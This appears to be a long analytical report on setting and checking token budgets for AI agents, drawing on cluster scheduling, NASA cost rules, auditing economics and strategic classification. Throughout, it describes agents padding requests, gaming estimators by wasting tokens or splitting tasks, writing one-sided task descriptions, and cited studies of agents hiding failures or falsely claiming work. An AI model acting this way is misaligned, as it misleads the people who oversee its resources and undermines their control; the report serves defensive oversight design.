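Separate figures for planning and stopping would help with agents too. Reserving 9 million tokens for each of the 20 invented repairs would take 180 million, although the repairs used only 66.8 million. A budget holder can plan with the average use per repair and still let a single repair run well past it.

The hard limit can't simply be the agent's own request, though. An inflated request does limited harm on a cluster, because a job that asks for 18 hours and finishes in two frees its processors for other users. But an agent allowed 9 million tokens may find a use for all of them, so the budget holder needs an independent basis for the limit as well as for the plan. A limit that is too low does less damage than on a cluster, because the system can pause an agent between calls and resume it if the budget holder approves more, whereas a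 program that runs out of memory crashes.

Prediction from simple records works best when jobs repeat, and even on clusters much of the useful repetition comes from a few people. *This is why ML-driven cluster scheduling remains widely impractical* found that removing the jobs of fewer than 4% of users could halve a model's performance at predicting running times. An agent that fixes the same kind of fault every night resembles those users. An agent that gets a different assignment each time is more like a new job on Autopilot. However, a new service soon builds up a record, while a one-off task ends before its record can help.

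Autopilot's scoring method also fails if a job's resource use depends on its limit. When an agent stretches its work to fill the time it is given, as GPT-6 Astra often did, the record doesn't show how much it would have used under a smaller budget. The estimator would have to try smaller budgets to find out.

The people in these studies don't seem to have tried hard to manipulate the scheduler. They typed round numbers, and the typical user of one San Diego machine chose among only three different values. But an agent might work out how the predictor uses its past usage to set its next budget. A predictor that uses only a few recent tasks is especially easy to influence. If it averages the last two, an agent can raise its budget for the next task by wasting tokens on two small repairs.

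## Comparing the request with the estimate

Even an honest request will rarely match an independent estimate, because estimators make errors. The budget holder so needs a tolerance, which is the largest multiple of the estimate an agent can request without being questioned. Lowering the tolerance catches more padding but also means questioning more honest requests.

### Choosing a tolerance

The right tolerance depends on how far off the estimator tends to be. In *Can your AI agent be cheaper?*, the estimator had one cheap trial run of each bug repair to work from, and the actual cost was at most 1.9 times its prediction in 90% of cases. With that tolerance, a budget holder could flag every request for more than 1.9 times the estimate.

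Working out what this check catches takes some assumptions. The logarithms of the estimator's errors follow a normal distribution centred on zero, so it is as likely to guess twice the true cost as half of it. An honest agent knows what the task needs and requests exactly that. A padding agent requests m times what it needs, without having seen the estimate. Since 90% of a normal distribution lies below 1.28 standard deviations, the standard deviation of the log error is

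σ = ln 1.9 / 1.28 = 0.50

and the share of padded requests that the check flags is

Φ((ln m − ln 1.9) / σ)

where Φ gives the share of a normal distribution below a given number of standard deviations. For a doubled request, the number is 0.10 and the share is 54%. The same formula gives the results for other tolerances:

| Tolerance | Honest requests flagged | Padded to 1.5 times the need | Padded to 2 times | Padded to 3 times |
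|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 21% | 50% | 72% | 92% |
| 1.9 | 10% | 32% | 54% | 82% |
| 3.0 | 1% | 8% | 21% | 50% |

With a tolerance of 1.9, the check misses almost half of doubled requests. Lowering the tolerance to 1.5 catches more of them but doubles the false alarms. Only a more accurate estimator can reduce both misses and false alarms.

Real results would probably be somewhat worse. The tolerance of 1.9 comes from only five repairs, and allowing for variation between single runs raises it to about 2.1, at which the check catches 47% of doubled requests. Honest agents also misjudge their needs. If they are typically off by a factor of 1.4 in either direction, a tolerance of 1.9 flags 14% of their requests instead of 10%.

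A budget holder can also set a lower limit, since a very low request may mean the agent has misunderstood the job. Pentagon officials treated an independent estimate more than 10% above the service's own as a warning. With errors as large as these, that rule would flag about 42% of honest requests as too low.

### Checking without a trial run

Without a trial run, the median error in the same experiment was 161%. Treating this as a typical factor of 2.6 gives σ = ln 2.6 / 0.674 = 1.42, because half of a normal distribution lies within 0.674 standard deviations of its centre. The tolerance then has to rise to about 6 to pass 90% of honest requests.

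That predictor was needlessly crude, and using the typical cost of the other four tasks instead brings the error down to a factor of about 1.75. The table compares all three, with 10% of honest requests flagged in each case:

| Basis of the estimate | σ | Tolerance | Padded to 1.5 times | Padded to 2 times | Padded to 3 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One trial run | 0.50 | 1.9 | 32% | 54% | 82% |
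| Typical cost of other tasks | 0.83 | 2.9 | 21% | 33% | 52% |
| No trial run, crude guess | 1.42 | 6.1 | 16% | 21% | 31% |

With the crude guess, the check flags a doubled request only about twice as often as an honest one. It can still catch an agent that asks for 20 times what it needs.

### How many flagged requests are padded

Most flagged requests may be honest even when the check works as intended. Suppose 50 of 1,000 requests are padded to double what the task needs and the other 950 are honest. With a tolerance of 1.9, the check flags 27 of the padded requests and 95 of the honest ones, so only 22% of those flagged are padded.

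The flag is still useful for deciding which requests to investigate. If each doubled request asks for 6 million tokens when 3 million would be enough, investigating a flagged request saves 0.66 million tokens on average, compared with only about 0.08 million for an unflagged one. These figures don't subtract the resources the investigation uses.

### Asking again until a request passes

An agent can weaken the check by submitting the same request several times. If the estimator's error is independent each time, a doubled request is rejected three times in a row with probability 0.54³, or about 16%, so it gets through at least once in three tries about 84% of the time.

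In practice, errors aren't fully independent from one try to the next. In *Can your AI agent be cheaper?*, averaging ten trial runs only reduced the multiplier from 1.9 to 1.7, so most of the error must stay the same across runs. If the error is split accordingly, a doubled request would get through in three tries about two thirds of the time, still well above the 46% for a single try.

The budget holder can prevent this by storing one estimate per task and replacing it only when the agent supplies new facts. If the estimator runs several times, the budget holder should average the results. With ten trial runs and a tolerance of 1.7, the check catches 65% of doubled requests.

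When the estimate is stored, an agent that can freely revise its request can start high and lower it a little at a time until it passes the check, ending up with almost exactly 1.9 times the estimate. The budget holder can discourage this by treating the first request as the one that counts and requiring an explanation for later reductions, just as for increases.

### Responding to a flag

Refusing a flagged request outright is rarely sensible, since 78% of flagged requests in the example above are honest. Asking for reasons is easy and often resolves the question. Suppose the estimate for the library repair is 3 million tokens, and the agent requested 9 million. Only about 1% of honest requests would be that far above the estimate. The agent points to the long test output, and the estimator confirms that it could add 1.28 million tokens, which raises the estimate to 4.28 million. The request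 is still above the tolerance, but it is much less suspicious because it is now 2.1 times the estimate, which would happen with about 7% of honest requests.

The budget holder can also get a second estimate, preferably from a different method. If its errors are just as large but independent, 1% of honest requests and 29% of doubled requests will fail both checks. Requiring two failures therefore reduces false alarms but lets more padding through. Averaging the two estimates for every request works better. The tolerance can then drop to about 1.6 with the same 10% false alarms, and the check catches 75% of doubled requests. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, it catches 62%.

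Another option is to grant the estimate instead of the request. Since the estimate is a median, half of the tasks with honest requests would run out of tokens. Granting 1.9 times the estimate would cover 90% of them. But if flagged requests are only ever reduced in this way, an agent loses nothing by asking for 100 million tokens every time, and its requests stop containing any information.

### Releasing the budget in stages

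The budget holder can also release the budget in stages, with the estimator making a new forecast before each stage after the first. TokenCast's forecasts during a run were considerably more accurate than the agents' own.

In the invented record of 20 repairs, releasing 2.5 million tokens at a time would let ten repairs finish in the first stage and eight more in the second, while one would need three stages and the most expensive would need six. The budget holder would release 87.5 million tokens and decide 15 times whether to continue. Granting 9 million to every repair would commit 180 million and still leave the most expensive one unfinished. With staged releases, an agent that wanted spare tokens for something else would never hold more than 2.5 million at a time.

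At each stage, the budget holder should compare the tokens the job is still expected to need with the value of the result. Tokens already used don't matter, because stopping won't bring them back. This rule is correct, but an agent can exploit it by asking for too little at the start. Suppose a repair is worth 8 million tokens and will take 12 million. With an honest forecast, nobody would start it. But if the agent requests 5 million, gets approval and uses them all, the repair needs only 7 million more, so continuing is now the right choice. Releasing the budget in stages therefore still requires an independent estimate of the whole job before the first stage.

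NASA, the US space agency, has formal stages of this kind. GAO's *NASA* (2026) explains that large projects need approval from senior officials before each new phase. If development costs grow to 15% or more above the baseline, the project must revise its plan. At 30%, NASA must set a new baseline, and Congress must reauthorise the project for work to continue beyond a certain time. For agents, a budget holder could let small overruns pass automatically and require a person's approval for large ones.

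### NASA's 70% rule

Setting a budget at a chosen percentile, as the UK does with its road uplifts, is also called budgeting to a confidence level. NASA has done this since 2009 with a joint confidence level, the probability that a project will meet both its budget and its schedule. The project team attaches costs and risks to each task in the schedule. Software then simulates the project thousands of times, with random delays and price changes. The project has to meet both its budget and its launch date in at least 70% of the simulations. NASA requires a written justification for budgeting below that level.

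The project's manager doesn't get all of this money. NASA funds the project at the 50% confidence level or higher and leaves the rest with more senior officials, who can move it between projects, according to the NASA Office of Inspector General's *Audit of NASA's Joint Cost and Schedule Confidence Level Process* (2015). Bitten and Hunt (2017) explain why in *Assessing the Impact of Confidence Levels in Funding and Budgeting NASA Science*. An earlier policy assumed that projects would return money they didn't need, but managers tend to find uses for it, such as an additional test.

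For a repair with an estimate of 3 million tokens and a σ of 0.50, the 70% level is 3.9 million. The agent would get 3 million, and the budget holder would keep 0.9 million in reserve. If 20 such repairs have independent errors and the budget holder can move unused tokens between them, a total of 78 million has nearly a 90% chance of covering them all. If every agent uses up its own 3.9 million, no tokens are left to move, and each repair still has a 30% chance of running out.

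Bitten and Hunt simulated sets of NASA missions with budgets set at different confidence levels. For a typical mix of small and large missions, costs grew 47% over plan with budgets at the 20% level, the usual level in the past, and 11% at the 70% level. About the same number of missions launched in 20 years at all levels from 55% to 70%, and they favoured 70% because it kept missions closest to plan. For a set of identical missions, 55% worked best. Higher budgets make overruns rarer but tie up money that could start other missions, so the best level depends on the mix of missions. Hunt worked in the NASA division responsible for the policy.

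By August 2015, ten projects with a joint confidence analysis had launched. Four came in under budget, one met its budget and five exceeded it, two of them by more than 10%. By comparison, 17 of 20 large projects had gone over budget in the decade before the rule, and average cost growth was 53%. However, the NASA Office of Inspector General measured three of the ten from revised budgets, including the Mars Science Laboratory, which cost 3% more than its revised budget but 83% more than its 2006 baseline.

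*The Efficacy of NASA's JCL Policy* (Prince, 2019) instead measured cost growth from the projects' own estimates at the preliminary design review. Development costs grew by an average of 28.0% for 13 missions under the policy and 27.5% for 25 missions without it. With so few missions and such varied results, the policy could still have raised or lowered average growth by about 25 percentage points. *The effect of policy changes on NASA science mission cost & schedule* (Lang, Hunt and colleagues, 2018) concluded that the policy had reduced growth as intended.

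The two views are partly compatible because they measure cost growth from different baselines. For one group of 15 missions, Prince found average growth of 26.0% from the projects' own estimates and 11.6% from NASA's official commitments, which include the reserve. The rule may have done little to improve the estimates while making the budgets larger and more realistic. Similarly, if an agent's budget holder sets the budget at a higher confidence level, the larger budget covers estimation errors but does not reduce them.

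A confidence level is also only as reliable as the forecast behind it. The Inspector General examined nine projects in depth and found that five had significant weaknesses in scheduling, risk assessment or cost estimating. Several teams had used the analysis to validate a figure they already had, instead of using it to find the budget needed for 70% confidence.

The rule also doesn't protect against extreme overruns. In the year to mid-2026, only three of NASA's 18 major projects in development reported cost overruns, according to GAO, but the Orion crew capsule accounted for almost 75% of the group's cumulative overruns. GAO's *NASA* (2025) reports a similar pattern since 2009, with three of 53 projects producing almost half of the total overruns. A budget with a 70% chance of being enough doesn't limit the cost in the other 30% of cases, so a budget holder also needs a point at which to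 stop a run and review it.

### The cost of starving honest work

A tight budget saves tokens if the agent would have wasted them, but otherwise it can raise the cost of each finished task. Suppose an honest agent's repairs need a median of 3 million tokens, with a σ of 0.50, and that an unfinished repair is worth nothing. The table compares an agent that stops when it is done with one that uses up whatever it gets:

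| Budget per repair | Repairs finished | Average use if the agent stops when done | Cost per finished repair | Cost per finished repair if the agent uses everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 million | 50% | 2.5 million | 5.1 million | 6.0 million |
| 5.7 million | 90% | 3.2 million | 3.6 million | 6.3 million |
| 9.0 million | 99% | 3.4 million | 3.4 million | 9.1 million |

The agent that stops when done spends little even with the 9 million token budget, because it leaves most of the tokens unused. For the other agent, the smallest budget gives the lowest cost per repair, although half of the repairs fail. A budget holder should therefore find out whether an agent leaves its surplus unused before deciding how strict to be. These figures assume that a run that hits its limit is lost. If the system can pause the agent and resume it later, a small first budget only causes some delay and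 takes up time for another decision.

Slack, meaning resources beyond what a job needs, can also lead to useful work that nobody planned. Arya, Fellingham and colleagues (2000), in *Capital Budgeting, the Hold-up Problem, and Information System Design*, point out that the prospect of slack can encourage a manager to search harder for a profitable project. They also describe the view that firms may not approve money for experiments when resources are tight, with the chance discovery of Post-it notes at 3M as the usual example. This is a weak reason to give an agent slack on a routine repair, but a better one for research, where the agent may need to try things it can't justify in advance. The budget holder could also grant an openly labelled allowance for experiments.

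### When an audit is worth its cost

Economists have studied the same problem between legislatures and government agencies, and between a company's headquarters and its divisions. *Agency Budgets, Cost Information, and Auditing* (Banks, 1989) models a case in which only the agency knows what its services cost, but the legislature can pay for an audit to find out. Under one procedure, the legislature accepts the agency's request, rejects it, or audits the agency and sets the budget at the true cost. Under another, it can respond with a counterproposal, which the agency accepts or rejects.

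A simplified, invented example shows how audits affect padding. A repair needs either 3 or 6 million tokens, with equal probability. The agent knows which and wants as many tokens as it can get. The budget holder sees only the request, but can find out how many tokens the repair needs through an audit that uses 0.6 million tokens.

If an agent caught padding its request still gets the 3 million tokens it needed, it loses nothing by asking for 6 million. Audits discourage padding only if they also carry a penalty. Suppose a caught agent also loses 6 million tokens from later budgets. Padding then gains the agent 3 million tokens when nobody audits the request and loses it 6 million when somebody does, so it stops being worthwhile once the budget holder audits more than a third of the large requests.

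But if agents stop padding, audits find nothing, and the budget holder has a reason to skip them to save tokens. Agents that expect this will start padding again. If the budget holder can't commit to auditing, the two sides reach an equilibrium in which one in five large requests is padded. An audit then saves an average of 0.2 × 3 million = 600,000 tokens, which is exactly what it uses. A budget holder who is known to audit regardless can do better, and one way to become known for this is to have a program randomly choose which requests to audit.

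The penalty should depend on the audit's findings, not on the flag. With a tolerance of 1.9, the check flags one honest request in ten, so if every flag carried a penalty of 6 million tokens, honest agents would lose an average of 0.6 million tokens per request. They could avoid the penalty by asking for less than they need. In the model, an audit also reveals the exact need, but for an agent's task, even a careful inspection of the code and a trial run only narrow the range of possible needs.

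### Why some slack remains

*The Capital Budgeting Process* (Harris and Raviv, 1996) studies how a company should divide money when its managers know more about their projects than headquarters does. According to the summary in *Optimal Dynamic Capital Budgeting* (Malenko, 2018), the best procedure in their model gives the manager an initial allocation and lets the manager ask for more at the risk of an audit.

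Take another invented case, in which repairs need anywhere from 2 to 8 million tokens, all equally likely. An audit takes a person's time, worth 3 million tokens. Every agent may use a fixed allowance without an audit, and the budget holder audits all larger requests and grants what the repair needs. Agents use up any surplus. The costs, in millions of tokens per request, are:

| Allowance | Requests audited | Cost of audits | Surplus | Total |
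|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | All | 3.00 | 0 | 3.00 |
| 5 | Half | 1.50 | 0.75 | 2.25 |
| 8 | None | 0 | 3.00 | 3.00 |

The best allowance is 5 million tokens. An agent that needs only 2 million then keeps a surplus of 3 million, even if everyone knows that such agents exist. Lowering the allowance would remove some of the surplus, but the extra audits would use more tokens than this saved. If an audit used only 0.5 million tokens, the best allowance would drop to 2.5 million. Harris and Raviv (1998), in *Capital Budgeting and Delegation*, likewise conclude that headquarters should delegate more when investigation is more expensive. An accurate estimator that uses few tokens therefore reduces the slack worth tolerating.

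Under the 1996 model, projects can get too little money if they use it well and too much if they use it badly. The surplus in the example corresponds to overfunding. Underfunding can be deliberate, because granting slightly less than a large request deserves makes false claims less rewarding, so fewer audits are needed to deter them.

Malenko extends the model to managers who make many requests over time. Headquarters gives the manager a spending account and tops it up at a steady rate. The manager pays for small projects from the account without an audit. Headquarters audits large projects and pays for them in full, even if the account could cover them. The manager has a reason not to waste money on small projects, because that would leave less for later ones. An agent with such an account would also gain little by splitting a request for 9 million tokens into three, since all three would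 come out of the same balance.

It is realistic to assume that the manager knows more. In a survey that Malenko cites, more than 70% of chief financial officers believed that division managers knew more about their businesses than headquarters did. *The Economics of Capital Allocation in Firms*, also based on a survey of financial executives, found that divisions commonly try to grow for their own sake and spend effort lobbying for capital. Headquarters responds by setting division budgets and requiring layers of approval.

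An AI agent may not respond to an account as a manager does. The manager in Malenko's model saves money because it will be useful later. An agent that runs for one task and then ends may have no interest in later budgets, so neither a shrinking account nor a future penalty would deter it. The budget holder would then have to rely on limits within the task, such as releasing the budget in stages.

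## How an agent can distort the task description

An agent that wants more tokens than its task needs can try to raise the estimate as well as the request. With a tolerance of 1.9, the request for 9 million tokens for the library repair fails the check if the estimate is 3 million, but passes if the estimate is 4.8 million. The estimator starts from the task description, so an agent that writes or edits the description has some influence over the estimate.

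No study appears to have directly tested whether an agent pads a request that a separate cost estimator will check. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that agents competing for a shared resource may misreport their need. The nearest experiments are about agents that misreport other things. In *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025), 11 agents worked on tasks with obstacles such as a failed download. Agents of every kind sometimes hid a failure or claimed to have done work they hadn't, although no user had encouraged them to lie. In *Evolving Deception* (2026), agents that had misstated private figures in simulated bidding described this as bluffing or negotiating skill.

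### False statements and one-sided accounts

A description can mislead without containing a false statement. In *Trilemma*, Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi (2026) simulated a workplace where personal agents divided up tasks for employees. Two of the agents learned from private messages that their employee wanted to avoid a certain colleague. They had instructions to keep such things private, but other agents pressed them for reasons. Of the 135 agents that tried to avoid the colleague, 41 made false claims, 66 misled using only true statements, and 28 did neither.

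The 66 typically offered a real consideration as if it were the deciding one. Even among the 41, only eight invented their claims outright. Most started from something true, such as past work, and drew a conclusion that contradicted other evidence they had read. About 30 in 100 agents made false claims whether or not they were told never to lie. These agents had a secret to protect, and all the results come from one scenario, so the rates may not apply to token requests. The results still suggest that an estimator who only checks whether each statement is true could miss much of the distortion.

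An honest agent can write an equally one-sided description. If it has just struggled with three failing tests, it may describe those at length and leave out the 200 that pass. Whether or not the agent meant to mislead, the estimate comes out too high and the remedy is to run the tests. Motive matters mainly when the budget holder is considering a penalty.

One way to investigate an agent's motive is to compare its behavior with and without that motive. In a second experiment by Taraz and colleagues, an agent could cite a four o'clock appointment as a reason to miss a meeting with a colleague. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in eight of ten runs when the employee it worked for wanted to avoid the colleague. When the employee had no such wish, agents usually offered to move the appointment. A budget holder could similarly fix the budget in advance for a random half of tasks and tell the agent so. If the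 agent reports more difficulties in the other half, its description of the tasks depends on whether it can influence the budget, though it may still believe what it writes.

### What changes the cost and what changes only the estimate

The agent has several ways to influence an estimate, and each works on only some kinds of estimator:

| What the agent supplies | Estimates it can move | Main defence |
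|---|---|---|
| Scope | Any estimate based on the description, including a trial run of the job it describes | The person who set the task writes the description |
| Claimed difficulty | Statistical models that use a difficulty rating, and language models | Inputs the agent can't edit |
| Comparable tasks | Reference classes, and models that look up similar tasks | Structured fields in place of free text |
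| Subtasks | Budgets added up from parts | A breakdown the agent can't change |
| Persuasive wording | Language models and people | A second estimate made without the agent's account |

The median of a fixed set of past repairs does not depend on anything the agent writes, but an agent could still receive that median three times by presenting one repair as three.

When choosing inputs, it helps to separate those that affect the real cost from those that are only correlated with it. Góis, Hegde and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Causal Features in Strategic Classification for Robustness and Alignment*, call the first kind causal and the second spurious. In their loan example, an applicant's income may affect whether they repay, while education may predict repayment only because both depend on social background. Earning more makes an applicant a better risk, while changing a spurious feature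 only makes them look like one.

For a software repair, the length of the test output is a causal feature, because the agent rereads the output on later calls. The length of the bug report is nearly spurious. Bugs that are expensive to fix may well have longer reports, so a statistical model could learn to use report length in its estimates. But if the agent adds 500 tokens to the report, rereading them on 40 calls uses only 20,000 tokens, less than 2% of a typical run of that length, while the model might raise its estimate by much more.

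Góis and colleagues prove that a classifier using only causal features can reach zero error after people adapt to it, if unobserved factors matter only within a limited range and people can change enough to move out of that range. Outside those conditions, dropping the spurious features loses useful information. Similarly, an honest agent's claim that a bug is difficult may be useful evidence, even though the claim doesn't make the bug harder.

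Causal features also have a drawback in budgeting that they don't have in lending. A bank benefits when applicants raise their income, but a budget holder doesn't benefit when an agent makes the task more expensive. For example, the agent might add to the repair a rewrite of the documentation that nobody asked for. The estimate for the larger job may be accurate, and the agent may use every token on it. Accurate measurement can't prevent this, so the person who set the task should write the description, whereas in defence the programme office does. If a user has written only a line or two and the agent has to fill in the rest, the estimator can estimate the cost of the additions separately so that the user can refuse them.

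Exaggerated difficulty is easier to guard against, because even experts' ratings of repair time were only weakly related to the number of tokens agents used. A statistical model fitted to such data would give difficulty ratings little weight, so an agent would gain little by exaggerating them.

### Anticipating exaggeration

An estimator can also expect exaggeration and allow for it. The standard theory comes from *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015), which describes a game between two players, Jury and Contestant. Jury publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting people. Contestant sees the rule and changes their own features whenever acceptance is worth more than the change costs. Jury wants to sort people by their original features, so it chooses its rule with that response in mind. In the paper's example, a school admits children partly by the number of books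 at home, which is a good predictor until parents buy books that go unread.

In an invented version for agents, a repair that involves ten or more files needs 6 million tokens, and a smaller one needs 3 million. The budget holder sees only the number of files the agent lists. Each false listing takes effort that the agent values at 1 million tokens, and the larger budget is worth 3 million more to it. The agent will add one or two false files if that brings the total to ten. It won't add three, because the effort would cancel out the gain.

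| Files involved | Tokens needed | Files listed, cut-off 10 | Budget | Files listed, cut-off 12 | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 3 million | 7 | 3 million | 7 | 3 million |
| 8 | 3 million | 10 | 6 million | 8 | 3 million |
| 9 | 3 million | 10 | 6 million | 9 | 3 million |
| 10 | 6 million | 10 | 6 million | 12 | 6 million |
| 11 | 6 million | 11 | 6 million | 12 | 6 million |
| 12 | 6 million | 12 | 6 million | 12 | 6 million |

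A cut-off of ten files gives two small repairs the large budget, while a cut-off of 12 gives every repair the right budget. But with the higher cut-off, an agent with ten or 11 files has to exaggerate the number to get the tokens it needs, and will run out if it lists its files honestly.

The right cut-off also depends on how much the agent loses by exaggerating. If it lost only 0.1 million tokens for each false file, it could still gain by adding 29 of them, and the cut-off would have to rise to 39. If it lost nothing, no cut-off would separate large repairs from small ones. An agent loses almost nothing by writing an extra sentence, so the budget holder will usually gain more by verifying claims than by adjusting the cut-off, because verification increases what the agent loses by making false ones.

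Hardt and colleagues found that their method beat a standard classifier on data about spam reviews from a Brazilian social network, even when the spammers changed their features only slightly. But they also proved that even approximating the best rule is computationally intractable for arbitrary costs. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that a fast general method for finding even a locally best rule is unlikely to exist.

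### How much weight to give a claim

Agents differ in how much they exaggerate, so no single correction fits them all. Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, represent this with a simple equation. Adapted to a budget request, the agent claims a need of

x = η + mβγ

where η is the true need, β is the weight the estimator gives to the claim, γ is how readily this agent exaggerates, and m is how easy this kind of claim is to inflate. The estimate is βx plus a constant that allows for average exaggeration. A higher weight makes exaggerating more rewarding, so agents do more of it.

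Their paper gives some illustrative weights. The invented case below reproduces them by assuming that, at full weight, exaggeration varies among agents almost as much as real needs do (0.94 times the standard deviation) and is unrelated to need. The average squared error, as a share of the error from ignoring all claims, is then

(1 − β)² + 0.875β⁴

| Weight on the claim | Error compared with ignoring it |
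|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 0.6 | 27% |
| 0.7 | 30% |
| 1.0 | 88% |

Taking claims at face value is hardly better than ignoring them. An estimator that keeps refitting the weight it gives to claims as new data arrive will settle at 0.7, the weight that best fits the claims agents make in response to it. But a weight of 0.6 gives a smaller error, because agents exaggerate less and their claims become more informative. The estimator has to hold the weight at 0.6, because refitting it to the data collected there would raise it to about 0.76 and bring the exaggeration back.

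Keeping the rule secret gives only weak protection. Hardt and colleagues point out that the details may leak and outsiders can often work out a rule from its decisions. Language models may not need leaks or past decisions to game it. In *How Strategic Agents Respond*, Xie, Rauch and Zhang (2025) simulated 1,000 people in each of five settings, including hiring and loan applications. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 advised these people on which features to change without seeing the decision rule. On average, the advice raised their scores about as much as in a theoretical model where people respond to the rule itself. An agent could similarly guess that more files and more failing tests mean a higher estimate.

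The gain from misreporting also depends on how much there is to share. *Incentive Compatible Mechanisms for Sequential Fair Resource Allocation with Private Demands* (2026) reports simulations in which agents could gain the most when resources were at an intermediate level. When demand varied less, the planner gained more from rules that made honesty worthwhile.

### Choosing the comparisons

Some estimators use the description to look up similar finished tasks. The system in *Agile Story-Point Estimation* (2026) retrieves past tasks and gives them to a small language model, which estimates the effort for the new one. *Story Point Estimation Using Large Language Models* (2026) reports that other software estimators have learned from the titles and descriptions of issues. It also found that language models estimated more accurately when their prompts included comparisons between tasks. Examples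 seem to affect accuracy, so an agent that can choose them may be able to make the estimate worse by picking bad ones.

In the library example, comparing the repair with other jobs in the same library instead of with other repairs tripled the budget. Even a completely accurate description could bring more of those jobs into the comparison if it dwells on the library.

The estimator can limit this distortion by searching on structured fields, such as repository, type of work, model and harness, and ignoring the prose. The system that runs the agent can fill in most of these fields. Type of work is harder because someone other than the agent should decide whether a job is a repair or a new feature. A retrieval system has an advantage here over a statistical model because people can see the tasks it used. The estimator can search with the user's original wording and again with the agent's, then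 look at the two lists of tasks if their typical costs are far apart.

Research on social-media bots gives some idea of how much protection such inputs offer. *Account-History Features for Social Bot Detection* (2026) tested classifiers on bot posts rewritten to match human habits in links, hashtags, mentions and capital letters. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the score of a classifier that read the posts fell from 0.842 to 0.785. The score of one that used only the accounts' behaviour stayed at 0.981. The test changed only the bots' text, so it doesn't show how well the second classifier would detect bots that also changed their behaviour.

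### Splitting and bundling the work

An agent that divides a task into subtasks can raise the total budget without exaggerating any of them. Suppose a task has four subtasks, each using an average of 1 million tokens with a standard deviation of 0.5 million. If token use is independent across subtasks and roughly normal, a budget at the 80th percentile is 1.42 million for each subtask, or 5.68 million altogether. For the task as a whole, the 80th percentile is only 4.84 million, because high use in one subtask is often offset by low use in another. Splitting the task therefore adds 17% to the budget. It can also bring each request below the size at which the budget holder starts checking.

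An agent can also hide an inflated request by bundling it with other tasks. If it asks for 6 million tokens for a repair that needs 3 million, the check has a fair chance of catching the excess. If it combines that repair with nine others that need 3 million each, it asks for 33 million tokens against a need of 30 million, which is within any sensible tolerance. Bundling can also increase the number of tokens the work uses. Two repairs of 40 calls each read a total of 2.74 million tokens in separate runs, but 5.14 million in a single run of 80 calls, because the agent rereads the context from the first repair during the second. The budget holder can require one request per task and a fresh context for each unrelated repair.

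In *Bounded Autonomy*, Chen, Lyu and colleagues (2026) built a system in which the operator's software, rather than the agent, divides each customer-service task into subtasks before work starts and gives each subtask a single token budget. The agent can plan as it likes within a subtask, but it can't create new ones, and it gets no extra budget for renaming or retrying a subtask.

Chen and colleagues set the budget using earlier runs without attacks. For each past task, they take the token count of the subtask that needed the most tokens. They then find a chosen percentile of those maximums across all tasks and add a correction based on tasks kept out of the fit. Every subtask in the same kind of work starts with this budget, regardless of any claims about its difficulty. The budget goes up only if the first call alone needs more.

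The limits did little harm on ordinary tasks. One model succeeded 76% of the time with or without them, and the other 86% of the time with them and 83% without. When attackers inserted oversized tool outputs, the unprotected agent used up to 912,800 tokens per task, while the protected one never averaged more than 219,300. But the protected agent did worse under the heaviest version of another attack, which left junk in the context. It finished 43% of tasks, compared with 57% for the unprotected agent. Chen and colleagues designed the system against outsiders who manipulate tool outputs, so they didn't test an agent that pads its own requests. The system also needs tasks that the operator can divide up in advance, so it suits booking a flight better than fixing an undiagnosed bug.

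### Text that a model reads

An estimator that is itself a language model reads the whole description, including the parts unrelated to cost. Researchers know more about how such models judge answers than about how they estimate budgets. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) reviews studies in which model judges favoured long or polished answers, their own outputs, and answers attributed to experts. Appeals to authority raised scores even when the prompt warned against them. Judges also tended to confirm a hypothesis suggested in the prompt.

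The biases differ between models. *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that several models preferred longer answers whatever their content, while Claude leaned towards shorter ones and GPT-4o was nearly neutral. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) found that models that handle images as well as text tend to favour their own outputs, which is another reason not to run the estimator on the same model as the agent.

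Earlier judgments can also influence new ones. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, asked eight models to grade answers from 0 to 5. In some prompts, they labelled the answer a revision and added a random earlier score below the pass mark. Seven of the eight models then gave lower grades on average, one by 0.7 points. In a follow-up on a single task, neither step-by-step reasoning nor a warning to ignore the earlier score reduced the effect, but the warning helped in a separate test where a model checked whether marketing messages broke the rules. The average effect was smallest for code review, at about 0.05 points.

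Grading an answer is different from estimating a job's cost, so these results are only a rough guide to cost estimates. They suggest that removing the agent's figure is safer than asking the estimator to disregard it. Before relying on a particular model, a tester can rewrite descriptions of finished tasks at different lengths, keeping the facts the same, and check whether its estimates change.

A second estimate made without seeing the agent's account protects against persuasive wording, even if nobody knows which biases the estimator has. *Grounded but Not Immune* concludes that even judges that can gather their own evidence are open to confirmation bias, so the estimator should inspect the code before reading anything from the agent.

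The budget holder can check whether the agent's account is worth reading by comparing estimates made with and without it against actual costs over, say, 100 finished tasks. The account is worth reading if the estimates that used it were usually closer to the actual costs. If they were mostly higher and no more accurate, the account is mainly inflating the estimates.

### Penalties for false facts

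US defence procurement has a rule for requesters who know more about their costs than the people paying. When officials negotiate a large contract without competition, for example because they expect only one offer, the contractor must hand over the facts behind its price and certify that they are accurate, complete and current. If defective data raised the price, the government can recover the difference with interest. A contractor that knew the data were defective must also pay a penalty equal to that difference.

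The certificate covers facts but not judgments, so a contractor has to disclose a supplier's quote or its own past labour hours but doesn't certify its forecast of how many hours the new work will take. The same distinction can apply to an agent's task description, where the length of the test output is a fact and the number of calls the repair will need is a forecast. Penalising wrong forecasts would punish honest agents for ordinary uncertainty. Requiring agents to disclose all relevant facts also covers the more common kind of misleading account in the workplace experiment, where agents made only true statements but left out what mattered.

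Suppose the agent reports that the library's tests print 8,000 tokens each time, which adds 1.28 million tokens to the estimate, but they really print 800. The tests should have added only 128,000, so the budget holder takes back about 1.15 million. As with audits, taking back the excess isn't enough to deter lying. With an additional penalty of the same amount, the agent should expect to lose tokens by lying if the budget holder catches more than half of false statements. The budget holder can deduct both amounts from the current budget, which would affect even an agent with no interest in later budgets. But the deduction may leave too few tokens to finish the repair, which would harm the user.

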